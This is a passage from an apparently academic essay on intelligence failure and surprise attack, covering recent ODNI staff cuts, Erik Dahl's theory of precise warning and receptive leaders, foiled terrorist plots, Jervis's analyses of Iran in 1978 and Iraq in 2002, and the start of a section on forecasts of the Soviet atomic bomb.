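Gabbard began to shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2025. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports her target as a cut of nearly 50%, while CBS News reports a cut from 2,000 people to around 1,300, or 35%. By August 2025, the office said more than 500 employees had left.

Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, became acting director in June 2026 and continued the cuts. The administration published few details, but data it gave to Congress showed about 200 departures in the weeks before The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* appeared, according to that article. Congressional aides said the office was then little more than half its size at the start of 2025.

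Pulte continued dismissing staff until the day the Senate was due to vote on his successor, Jay Clayton. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that he announced a fifth and "near final" round without saying how many people would lose their jobs. The reductions may not last, because in November Clayton was asking some of the former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which relayed an NBC News report.

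Two decades after Congress created the office to prevent another September 11, the government cut it roughly in half. The timing fits the atrophy of reform that Betts described, but the details fit less well. Atrophy happens because people forget why they adopted a safeguard, and here the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, reminded Pulte in writing. By 2007, when the office was only a few years old and memories of the attacks were still fresh, lawmakers from both parties had already made Gabbard and Cotton's main complaint, excessive bureaucracy. President Trump's long-standing hostility to the intelligence agencies is another likely cause.

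The pattern of the cuts also suggests that the government had not simply forgotten September 11. The Spokesman-Review reports that the cuts did not significantly affect the Counterterrorism Center, the part of the office most closely tied to the attacks. They fell heavily on the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies on subjects such as Russia and China. The government therefore kept its main safeguard against another September 11 but weakened a body that might warn of a different disaster.

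Zegart's account better explains why the office was so easy to shrink. Much of its staff was on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and 45 of the first 51 people Pulte removed went back to those agencies. The cuts do not show that American intelligence has become worse at preventing surprise. If Zegart was right in 2007 that the office was mostly an extra layer, part of what the government removed may have done little good.

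## Dahl's theory: precise warning and leaders who will act on it

Zegart argued that the American agencies found the vital information about the September 11 plot and then lost it. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, thinks they never had information precise enough to act on. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compares failures with successes and concludes that preventing a surprise attack requires both precise tactical warning and decision-makers willing to listen to it and act on it.

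Dahl was once closer to the orthodox school. In *Warning of Terror* (2004), a master's thesis on the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, he suggested that intelligence failure may be inevitable because intelligence is a complex system. He took the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems normally produce accidents because of how they work. By 2013 Dahl was more hopeful, and he titled his book's introduction "Breaking the First Law of Intelligence Failure". The "law" is Wirtz's point that the signals are always somewhere in the system before a failure.

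### Why general warnings seldom lead to action

A leader who has only strategic warning would have to pay for many precautions and keep them up indefinitely. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* adds that officials bear a disproportionate cost if they act on a warning that doesn't come true. Dahl stresses the lack of proof. In a talk summarized in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure*, he said that a decision-maker "isn't going to buy" even great analysis without solid evidence. (START is a terrorism research consortium.)

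He therefore rejects the usual explanation of September 11, that officials failed to "connect the dots", or combine clues they already had. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), a Belfer Center policy brief, he argues that the information needed to stop the next attack has probably not been collected yet. If he is right, better analysis and reorganization will do little to prevent it.

Dahl also doubts that the main problem was a lack of imagination. Some of the analysts and commissions that warned of terrorism before 2001 had raised the possibility of a suicide hijacking. Aviation officials received a warning that terrorists might use airliners as bombs, but they were not convinced because it lacked solid evidence. More imagination would presumably have produced more warnings with the same weakness.

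### Five cases in a table

Dahl's five main cases fit into a table of his two conditions.

| | Receptive decision-makers | Unreceptive decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise tactical warning** | Midway, 1942; New York plot, 1993 | None |
| **No precise tactical warning** | None | Pearl Harbor, 1941; embassy bombings, 1998; September 11, 2001 |

Midway is the easiest case to place, since Nimitz had a forecast of the place and date and moved his carriers to meet the attack. Pearl Harbor is harder. An essay in E-International Relations that draws on Dahl's book says most of the warnings before the attack were strategic, though a few were tactical. Jamie Sculerati, who reviewed the book for Air University, understood Dahl to mean that the information was available and that the main difference was how receptive the commanders were. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian who reviewed Dahl's book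 together with the book *Constructing Cassandra*, understood him to mean that the agencies had failed to collect enough specific intelligence. Burkett's reading fits the rest of the theory better.

In 1993, Islamist extremists planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, the Lincoln and Holland tunnels and other New York landmarks. An FBI informant among them provided very precise warning, and the authorities arrested the men in Queens while they were mixing fuel and fertilizer in steel drums. Officials were also receptive to the warning because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center only a few months earlier.

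On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. According to Thompson's *Failure to Prevent U.S. Embassy Bombings in East Africa*, American intelligence had gathered information on al-Qaeda in the region for years. Herman Reinhold, in another review for Air University, reports Dahl's view that officials knew al-Qaeda was hostile but had no warning specific enough to make them act. Sculerati adds that significant contradictions in the reports made decision-makers less attentive than they should have been.

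Dahl accepts that the agencies gave strategic warning before September 11 but finds no tactical warning of the attack. It is less clear how receptive leaders were. Tenet had declared war on bin Laden in a 1998 memo, but few officials outside the counterterrorism units acted as if the country were at war.

The two successes met both conditions and the three failures met neither, so these cases alone can't show that both conditions are necessary. Precise warning might be enough, and leaders might be receptive only because the warning was precise. Testing each condition separately requires cases that met only one of them.

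Admiral Theobald fits the top right cell because he dismissed a fairly precise warning about the Aleutians as a Japanese trick. His case supports Dahl, although he might have lost the islands anyway. The alert of late 1999 fits the bottom left cell because the White House took a general threat seriously without knowing about the plan to bomb Los Angeles airport. A customs inspector stopped the bomber, which shows that a plot can fail without precise warning, but a government can't rely on such luck.

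### How 176 terrorist plots failed

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, of which 103 were domestic and 73 overseas. He used only public sources and left out Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if the terrorists never carried it out, or if they tried but killed none of their targets and caused no significant destruction.

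Fifteen of the plots failed when attempted, and the plotters called off nine others. It is unknown or disputed why another 24 failed. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128. The table shows how many of these plots involved each factor, and some involved more than one.

| Factor | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and public tips | 66 | 14 |
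| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

Human sources helped stop 74% of the domestic plots but only 36% of the overseas ones. Most of these sources were ordinary informants and members of the public, not spies inside foreign terrorist cells. Dahl's later counts are similar. He told START that traditional police methods had helped foil more than 75% of 109 domestic plots since September 11.

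The Fort Dix plot shows how such a case develops. In January 2006 a group of men asked a New Jersey electronics store to copy a videotape to DVD. An employee saw men on the tape chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He wasn't sure it mattered, but he called the police the next day, and the tape eventually reached the FBI. The bureau placed two informants in the group, and one recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. After watching for 15 months, agents arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried to buy machine guns. A jury convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers.

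The employee's tip named no target or date, so it was not a precise warning. The FBI obtained precise information only because several people took the vague tip seriously. In this case receptivity came before precision, a sequence that Dahl's theory underemphasizes.

The data have a larger weakness, which Dahl admits. Like the historians who study only disasters, he chose his cases by their outcome, so he can't tell whether informants were just as common in groups whose attacks succeeded. Informants may also mainly catch careless amateurs. Dahl wrote in 2008 that none of the recently disrupted plots had involved al-Qaeda's "first team".

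Some of the foiled plots Dahl counts may not have been plots. One of his case studies is about six men from Lackawanna, New York, who attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001. They were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them in 2002, and investigators found no firm evidence that they intended one. Dahl's rules exclude people who merely supported a terrorist group, so it is hard to see why he counted this case as a foiled plot.

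A fair test must include successful attacks as well as foiled ones. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined 86 foiled and executed plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* is part of a project that covers 121 American plots and 314 in allied countries, including attacks that succeeded.

*39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011) draws a different lesson from the same kind of evidence, giving most of the credit to better information sharing and intelligence gathering after 2001. Dahl's third case study partly supports this view. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway, and at least some of the early information about him came from British intelligence. The investigation nearly went wrong when New York police questioned an imam without telling federal officials, and the imam alerted Zazi. The kind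 of poor coordination that Zegart describes could have ruined the case even with precise intelligence.

### What makes leaders receptive

In Dahl's account, leaders listen when a warning is specific and a recent attack has convinced them that the threat is real. The Lackawanna case shows the effect of a recent attack. In 2001, an anonymous letter told the FBI's Buffalo office that terrorists were recruiting in the town and named eight men who had supposedly gone to the camp. The FBI already had the letter and had begun watching the men by June, but it became seriously concerned only after September 11, although intercepted e-mails and a detainee's statements also later added to the evidence.

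Trust in the analyst also matters. The abstract of *Pearl Harbor and Midway* attributes the American success at Midway to Rochefort's ability to convince Nimitz to trust his analysis. By spring 1942 Rochefort's unit was issuing daily assessments, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), so Nimitz probably had a record to judge it by. This is useful for reformers because an agency can build trust without waiting for a disaster to make leaders receptive. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) offers a less hopeful explanation, that leaders' worldviews and political priorities shape how they respond to warnings.

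An observer can measure receptivity before the outcome is known by looking at what leaders do. Safford records that one carrier group sailed for Midway on May 28, a second joined it on June 2, and the military filled the island's air station with planes beyond its capacity. Anyone who knew of these moves could have called Nimitz receptive two days before the battle. Predicting receptivity before a warning arrives is harder, but a leader's response to earlier warnings would give some indication.

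Willingness to act is not enough, however. As with an agency's alarms, a useful measure would compare how often leaders act on well-supported warnings with how often they act on weak ones.

### Is the theory circular?

Burkett complains that when policymakers reject a warning, Dahl still blames the intelligence agencies, because he assumes the warning was not clear or specific enough. If "precise" only means "convincing to the leader", no leader can ignore a precise warning, and no case can refute the theory.

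Dahl uses a Japanese raid on Honolulu in March 1942, called Operation K, to show that good analysis doesn't persuade leaders without hard evidence. Rochefort inferred that an operation might be coming and warned his commanders, who answered that there were no indications of an attack. Two Japanese aircraft then flew over the city at night and dropped bombs that exploded harmlessly.

Dahl's theory can avoid circularity if researchers judge a warning by its content and the evidence behind it, without looking at how leaders reacted. Rochefort's warning was imprecise because he had not fully broken the code and did not know for sure that an attack was coming. A critic could have seen this before anyone responded, whereas it would be circular to call the warning imprecise because the commanders rejected it.

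Another difficulty is that the commanders dismissed the warning only three months after Pearl Harbor, when they should have been unusually receptive. Dahl can reply that leaders need solid evidence even after a disaster, but then receptivity depends largely on precision and is not really a separate condition. That would also explain why none of his five cases falls in an empty cell of the table. Theobald's case is therefore important because it shows that a leader can reject even precise intelligence.

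Dahl anticipated the complaint that he was "setting the bar too high" for intelligence agencies. He replied that a surprise does as much harm whether or not the agencies "called it right". This is true, but it doesn't justify blaming them when leaders ignore a precise warning. It is clearer to call such a case a policy failure.

### Precise warning may be unavailable

Dahl's advice is of little use when nobody can get a precise warning. An older CIA article on strategic warning quotes a 1966 American estimate that intelligence would probably not reveal a Soviet intention to attack "until a few hours before the attack, if at all". Missiles could have arrived before anyone acted on such a warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the Army War College, also holds that intelligence is not designed to predict specific events. Domestic terrorists' plans are easier to detect than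 those of a foreign leader preparing for war in secret, because terrorists need recruits, weapons and materials, and getting these brings them into contact with possible informants.

How precise a warning must be also depends on who receives it. Sculerati points out that military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty, whereas police must build a case for court and may set ambiguous information aside. Dahl's conventional cases involve commanders and his terrorist cases mostly involve law enforcement, so some of the differences between the two sets of cases may come from who received the warning.

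General warning can also help an agency obtain precise warning. Proctor (2024) distinguishes four kinds of warning work, from exploring new threats, which guides strategy and spending, to persuading decision-makers to act, and argues that agencies need all four. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing pushed the New York police into looking for other extremist groups. A good strategic warning might have done the same without a disaster. Dahl's plot data can't be used to measure this contribution, because they record what exposed each plot but not why anyone was looking for it.

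Reviewers also question his choice of cases. Reinhold finds Dahl's nine additional short case studies, from the Korean War to the invasion of Kuwait, too cursory to help much. For the 1973 war, Dahl examines only what the Americans failed to foresee, although Israel was the country attacked. Reinhold also asks what Washington could have done about the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even with perfect warning. Sculerati would have liked Dahl to include the bombings of Khobar Towers, an American military housing complex in Saudi Arabia, in 1996 and of the USS *Cole* in 2000. These were terrorist attacks on military targets, so they could have helped separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the threat.

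### Between the two schools

Dahl agrees with the reformists that governments can prevent more surprises, and like Levite he credits much of the success to better collection. He shares the orthodox school's concern that leaders may not listen and its doubt that reorganization helps much. He disagrees with Betts's 1978 view that collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes. But by 2007 Betts also blamed September 11 mainly on a lack of unambiguous information, so their views on that case are close.

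Dahl disagrees more sharply with Zegart, partly on the evidence of the New York plot. The same agencies that stopped it had failed to stop the World Trade Center bombing a few months before, so he concludes that reorganization is not the answer. The comparison proves that a badly organized system can succeed, but it does not rule out that a better organized one would succeed more often. The case was also a weak test of whether the CIA and the FBI could share what they knew, because the decisive source worked for the FBI. In the al-Mihdhar case, sharing a name would have let the FBI start the kind of surveillance Dahl recommends.

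Dahl's main proposed reform is to gather more intelligence inside the United States through informants, public tips and long surveillance. He admits that this raises hard questions about civil liberties and wants a public debate about them. The Lackawanna arrests illustrate the danger, because officials who are receptive to warnings after a recent attack can mistake people who have given up violence for an active terrorist cell.

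## Iran in 1978 and Iraq in 2002: what better analysis would have changed

Dahl's remedy, better collection, works best when there is a plot for an informant to reveal. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 followed no such plot, and even its leaders did not foresee its course. In 2002, American agencies made the opposite error about Iraq and reported weapons programs that no longer existed. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis concludes that analysts made serious mistakes in both cases, but that avoiding them would have made their judgments less certain rather than different, and would hardly have changed policy. If he is right, an agency could correct its defects and still get the most important questions wrong.

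### Why the CIA expected the Shah to survive

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, was a close American ally. Protests spread in January 1978 after a newspaper insulted Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric. The Shah left the country a year later, and Khomeini took power in February 1979. Balzer (2019) recounts in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* that President Carter had complained to his advisers in November 1978 about the quality of the intelligence. Robert Bowie, the head of the CIA's analytic branch, asked Jervis to investigate with John Devlin, a CIA analyst close to retirement.

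*Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) covers the period from mid-1977 to November 7, 1978, by which time the CIA had accepted that the Shah might fall. Devlin and Jervis compared the reports the analysts received with what the analysts wrote, and interviewed the people involved. They did not judge the intelligence collectors or American policy. The analysts had clearly failed to foresee events, but Devlin and Jervis gave no short answer to whether the analysts had also fallen below a reasonable standard.

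The analysts believed that the Shah would use force if he was in real danger, and that his opponents were too divided to stay together. Both beliefs were reasonable, since the Shah had an effective army and secret police, and his opponents ranged from liberal politicians to clerics. A draft estimate of September 6, 1978, called the chance that the riots would grow out of control "relatively small".

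Neither belief was easy to disprove in time. The Shah might tolerate one demonstration and still crush the next, and his opponents might stay united for now and split later. The analysts found his restraint reassuring because they thought he would have cracked down if the danger were serious. Devlin and Jervis point out that little short of a crisis that shook the regime could have proved the analysts wrong, and by then a warning would have come too late to be much use. The two beliefs also conflicted, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for it to split, the harder a crackdown would become.

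American officials had once known the Shah better. In 1951 the embassy described his indecisiveness as a permanent trait. He fled Iran during the coup of 1953 that saved his throne, and in 1963 his prime minister had to order the troops to fire on Khomeini's supporters. Klaus Knorr, a political scientist who reviewed the post-mortem for Bowie, found that estimates from the early 1960s predicted a violent upheaval in the long run, but those from March 1966 onward described the Shah as secure. Knorr could not explain the change. This defect was correctable because the analysts could easily have reread these files, though the files would not have shown whether the Shah had since grown more decisive.

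Another problem was that Washington was urging the Shah to liberalize, which made the crackdown that the CIA expected less likely. Analysts were not supposed to comment on American policy, and when Jervis asked them about the contradiction, they said they had not noticed it. This supports Betts's claim that nobody can fully separate intelligence from policy, though the CIA could have relaxed the rule.

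The Shah also had lymphatic cancer, but two years before his exile the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that he was "in fine health" (Byrne 2019, *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*). The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report* (1984) noted the apparent lack of any medical or psychological analysis of the Shah, on whom the whole regime depended.

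### Few analysts and a single cassette

Iranian domestic politics had been a low priority for years. The CIA had two political analysts and two economic analysts working on Iran, and the two pairs rarely discussed the country in depth. Almost no Americans in Tehran spoke good Farsi. Khomeini's sermons circulated freely on cassette, but the leading CIA analyst received only one tape, even after telling his colleagues in Tehran where in the bazaar they might find them.

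Jervis disagrees with the many people who still believe that the CIA went wrong because it relied on SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. Bowie shared that belief, and the 1984 review says that ties to SAVAK heavily influenced American views. But almost none of the reports Jervis read on Iranian politics came from SAVAK, which collected a great deal about the protests but did not share it. The analysts may have absorbed SAVAK's outlook in less direct ways, but the documents he read suggest that a lack of information was a bigger problem than biased information.

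Better collection would have helped up to a point. Americans who talked to people in the mosques and bazaars might have learned how widely Iranians hated the Shah. But people decide whether to join a revolution partly by guessing whether others will, and those guesses can change within days. As far as Jervis knows, no other government was deeply alarmed much before November 1978 either.

The analysts also had little opportunity to consider whether the regime could fall. Their main outlet was a daily bulletin of short items about the latest events. Devlin and Jervis found no paper from the period devoted mainly to this question. The CIA had begun a longer estimate, but the August 1978 draft was titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985", and the agencies never approved it.

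Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) studied the diplomats' side in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution as an intelligence failure*. They combined a close reading of memoirs and documents with computer analysis of State Department cables, including those to and from the embassy and consulates in Iran. They used traffic analysis, which tracks the flow of messages, and sentiment analysis, which scores the tone of their wording. They found that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how serious the situation was until too late, while officials in Washington were busy with other events.

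This method reduces the risk of hindsight bias, because a computer can process all the cables, while a historian may remember only the few that proved right. It can't show whether a more alarming cable would have persuaded anyone. Jervis was also one of the four authors, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier work. Byrne judges the embassy less harshly, citing a message in which it identified Khomeini as the movement's symbolic leader and tried to explain to Washington the religious opposition. But he adds that much of this reporting was sent in low-priority forms that senior officials would not normally see. Zegart would call this a failure of transmission.

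### How CIA officials answered

Bowie and several advisers wrote replies to the post-mortem in July 1979. Bowie thought it owed too much to hindsight and made the revolution look inevitable too early. He also wrote that analysts had reason to wait for strong evidence, because estimates had wrongly predicted the Shah's fall for nearly twenty years. This resembles Betts's argument that false alarms dull the response to a true one. Knorr found Bowie's explanation implausible, because the early estimates had placed the upheaval in the distant future.

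Others thought Devlin and Jervis had underestimated the influence of policy. David Blee, who had been responsible for estimates on the region, had wanted to title the Iran estimate "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?" He recalled that the Pentagon's intelligence representatives had orders to oppose the title because it seemed to cast doubt on military aid to the Shah. Bruce Palmer, a retired general, considered Iran more a failure of policy than of intelligence.

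The best criticism came from William Leonhart, a former ambassador, who complained that the post-mortem kept calling for "more thorough" analysis without stating what such analysis would have concluded. The summary did say that better methods would have improved the chances of recognizing the danger before November, but it also judged that the analysts probably could not have seen how extreme the danger was much before September. Better analysis might therefore have given about two months' more warning.

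Balzer believes that the warnings were good enough by September and that the Carter administration's real failure was that it did not reconsider its support for the Shah. His own evidence only partly supports this. The embassy saw that the Shah had underestimated the challenge, but the senior diplomat Charles Naas had "no doubt" that the Shah would use force if it became essential. On September 27 Bowie's team briefed the Senate from a paper predicting that the Shah would "probably meet the challenge". Carter's advisers could have asked harder questions, but it is hard to call this a policy failure when the agencies were still reassuring them.

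Events after the agencies changed their minds better support Jervis. In late November Carter asked George Ball, who had opposed escalation in Vietnam, for an independent assessment. Ball predicted that the Shah could not survive in his present role and proposed a council to arrange a transfer of power. Byrne writes that Ball's advice had virtually no effect. Jervis argues that by November the United States had almost no effective options left, though he concedes it had more in the spring and summer. Two more months of warning might have led to an earlier debate, but the administration was divided, and the outcome depended mainly on Iranians.

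### The estimate on Iraqi weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors worked there until 1998. In 2002, as the Bush administration prepared to overthrow Saddam Hussein, Congress insisted on a formal estimate of his weapons programs. The intelligence agencies wrote it in great haste and issued it in October.

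In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, was adding to its chemical weapons and had mobile laboratories for making biological ones. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program, finding the evidence insufficient, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq meant its drones to carry chemical or biological agents. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs.

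The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb did so in 2005. According to Jervis, the committee blamed "groupthink" and found that analysts had built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The commission criticized them for never considering that Saddam had ended his programs. Jervis accepts the commission's criticism but thinks "groupthink" is the wrong word, because it describes small, close groups and many of these analysts worked alone or in large, changing groups. He also accuses the Senate committee of counting an inference as reasonable only if it later proved correct.

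The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq was secretly importing. In 2001 a CIA analyst with experience in the uranium industry quickly concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. His superiors told policymakers this before other agencies had studied the tubes. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, but the Army's specialists, who had overlooked an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, said the tubes would make poor rockets. The Energy Department still thought Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, and nobody asked how Iraq could do this without the tubes. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, apparently did not learn of the dispute until the agencies were writing the estimate.

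The main source on the mobile laboratories was an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. German intelligence restricted access to him, and the only American who met him came away skeptical. American analysts saw only summaries of German summaries. The CIA's own officers, who had the most experience at spotting fabricators, did not begin checking him until late 2002. These are the kind of defects Zegart describes. They do not depend on any permanent limit of human judgment, and better procedures could have exposed them.

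### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Analysts had good reason to expect Iraq to hide its weapons. After the 1991 war, they had discovered that Iraq's programs were far larger than they had thought, and Iraqi officials had often lied to the inspectors. But the analysts treated concealment as a fact and never tested it. In one memo, the CIA concluded from "years of fruitless searches" that the biological weapons units were well hidden. When satellite photographs contradicted one of Curveball's main claims, analysts dismissed them as Iraqi deception.

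A hypothetical calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an analyst believes with probability 0.8 that Iraq has weapons programs. Inspectors then search and find nothing, which would happen with probability 0.95 if there were no programs. Let *e* be the probability that existing programs would escape detection. By Bayes's rule, the analyst's probability that Iraq has programs should now be 0.8*e* / (0.8*e* + 0.2 × 0.95).

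| Chance that existing programs escape detection | Belief in programs after a fruitless search |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

An analyst who thinks Iraq hides things very well can logically give a fruitless search almost no weight, while one who trusts the inspectors should conclude that the programs probably don't exist. They disagree about concealment, so they should examine that assumption. A fruitless search suggests that any existing programs are well hidden, as the CIA memo said, but it also makes their existence less likely.

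Repeated searches that find nothing should gradually persuade even the first analyst. With *e* at 0.7, three independent searches would lower the belief from 0.8 to 0.62. Real searches are not independent, since a well-hidden program can escape all of them, but agencies could still have estimated how much the inspectors were likely to miss. The British inquiry under Lord Butler found that the inspectors who returned before the war had time to check only half of Britain's leads. If programs were equally likely to be at any of those sites and the inspectors missed nothing where they looked, *e* would be about 0.5 and belief should have fallen to 0.68.

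The agencies could also have looked for other missing evidence. If Iraq was building centrifuges, it should have been seeking parts other than tubes, and if it had mobile biological laboratories, they should have had safety equipment. Analysts gave little weight to the absence of either. They also took Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of forbidden weapons, although Iraq also used them to buy legitimate goods.

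Jervis thinks the analysts were persuaded mainly because the programs seemed plausible. Saddam had used poison gas, had sought nuclear weapons and was obstructing the inspectors. The true explanation was much stranger. He wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, and his scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. When President Bush saw the evidence the CIA proposed to make public, he asked if it was the best they had, and Tenet called the case a "slam-dunk". Jervis thinks Bush was judging the specific evidence while Tenet was thinking of the whole plausible picture, and that much of the analysts' false certainty came from not separating the two.

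### Did political pressure cause the error?

Jervis expected to agree with the popular explanation that the agencies told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear, but he changed his mind after comparing what different agencies had said at different times. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war apparently also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The CIA had begun its mistaken analysis of the aluminum tubes in early 2001, before there was much pressure. The agencies also resisted strong pressure to report that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. The dissenters included the intelligence offices of the State Department and the Air Force, even though both belonged to departments that made policy.

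These comparisons show that analysts could make the error without pressure, but not that pressure had no effect. The agencies may have resisted pressure on al-Qaeda because the evidence was so weak, and given way on weapons because the evidence was ambiguous and they already half agreed. Jervis himself suspects that foreign services reached the same belief with less certainty. He also acknowledges that analysts can shade their judgments without knowing it, which would explain why investigators found nobody who admitted to bowing to pressure. Richard Kerr, who had led one of the CIA's own reviews, suggested to a Senate interviewer that such analysts might have known better than to talk to investigators.

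Jervis and his critics also read one famous document differently. In July 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of British foreign intelligence, returned from Washington and reported that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy." Jervis says Dearlove meant the supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, because the British agreed with the Americans about the weapons. But Dearlove had just mentioned both terrorism and weapons, and he could have agreed with the Americans about the weapons while still objecting to how they were arranging the evidence.

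The best evidence of political influence comes from the last months before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq, found nothing at a supposed biological weapons site and saw Iraqis using the aluminum tubes for rockets, yet neither American nor British agencies reassessed their judgments. Jervis suspects they stopped looking hard at the evidence once they understood the war would happen anyway. When one CIA officer questioned Curveball's reliability, his boss replied that the "Powers That Be" were probably not very interested. Political pressure therefore probably explains the excessive certainty and the failure to reconsider better than it explains the original belief.

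### Less certain, or different?

The phrase "less certain" is too vague to settle Jervis's argument. An analyst whose estimate of the probability that Iraq had weapons falls from 0.95 to 0.75 still expects to find them, but one whose estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.46 does not.

Jervis is most convincing about Iraq's chemical weapons. Saddam had used them before, and no analyst in 2002 had good evidence that he had given them up. Jervis's own account points to a different conclusion about the nuclear program. He writes that if someone else had first analyzed the tubes, the CIA would probably have agreed with the State Department's bureau that the evidence did not establish a restarted program. Without Curveball, the agencies could have said little about the size of any biological program. "We don't know whether Iraq has restarted its nuclear program" is a different judgment from "it has", even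 though neither means that the program has ended.

Jervis also believes that a more careful estimate would not have stopped the war. Bush said that he would have invaded even if he had known the truth, and Jervis thinks this was essentially right once Bush began moving toward war in the winter of 2001–02. No analyst could honestly have promised that Saddam had given up his weapons programs for good. But Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed support from people less committed to war. Jervis concedes that Secretary of State Colin Powell, many Democrats and many members of Blair's Labour Party overcame their doubts only because they believed Iraq's weapons were a growing threat. Powell spent several days questioning intelligence officials before he presented the case to the United Nations in February 2003. If they had told him that the evidence on biological weapons rested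 largely on one man whom no CIA officer had properly checked, he might at least have given a weaker speech. Better analysis could therefore have made the war harder to launch, though it probably would not have changed Bush's aim.

"Less certain" more fairly describes what better analysis could have achieved in Iran. If analysts had reread the old files and questioned the two beliefs about the Shah, they might have warned by September that he could fall, but they could hardly have predicted his fall.

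### Jervis's reforms

Most of the reforms that Jervis recommends would make analysts expose their reasoning to criticism:

- Before judging a claim, analysts should list the evidence they would expect to see if it were true, and report what is missing.
- They should present alternative explanations and make explicit predictions, so that they notice when events depart from their beliefs.
- In a "premortem", they should imagine that their conclusion has proved wrong and work out how that could have happened.
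- Colleagues from other fields should review important papers, as academics do.
- A permanent staff should study successes and false alarms as well as famous failures. It should keep this work separate from decisions about punishment, as hospitals do when doctors review deaths.

Each of these reforms addresses a mistake that analysts made over Iran or Iraq. A premortem in 1978, for example, might have led them to ask why the Shah might not use force. The reforms are cheap compared with satellites or spies, and none requires a change in human nature. To that extent the two cases support the reformist school. But Jervis is closer to Betts on how much the reforms can achieve. He expects modest results, since good reasoning will still lead to wrong answers when an adversary behaves as oddly as Saddam did. He also doubts that leaders will welcome more careful estimates, because they need confidence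 and political support, and uncertainty weakens both.

The record of earlier attempts at reform also favors the orthodox school. In 1979 Devlin and Jervis wrote that the CIA's analytic branch had everything it needed for peer review "except appreciation of its value". Many years later Jack Davis, a veteran CIA officer, said that the agency had everything it needed "except the will to do it". The agencies have set up evaluation staffs several times and then abolished them. Some changes lasted, such as the CIA's reorganization of its analysts by region in the 1980s, which brought political and economic specialists closer together. But in 2002 weapons specialists dominated the work on Iraq, and the regional analysts, who knew more about Saddam's politics and fears, had only a minor part.

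## Technological surprise: the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik

American intelligence analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years, even though American scientists had built one by 1945 and knew what the work involved. A new weapon also looks easier to forecast than a revolution, because it depends more on physics, factories and raw materials than on anyone's state of mind.

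Technological surprise means being unprepared for a rival's new capability, its timing or its significance. An agency that wants to avoid it has to answer four questions:

1. Can the rival build it?
2. When will the rival succeed?
3. Has the rival already succeeded?
4. What will the new capability change?

An intelligence agency needs different evidence to judge whether a state can build a weapon, when it will do so, and whether it has tested one, so the agency can answer one question correctly and get another wrong. American analysts never doubted that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. They misjudged when it would do so, but they learned within weeks that it had exploded one.

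### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. Its analysts admitted in October 1946 that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork", but they became more confident over the next three years. The table shows their main forecasts, most of them quoted from declassified files in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

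| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | "some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

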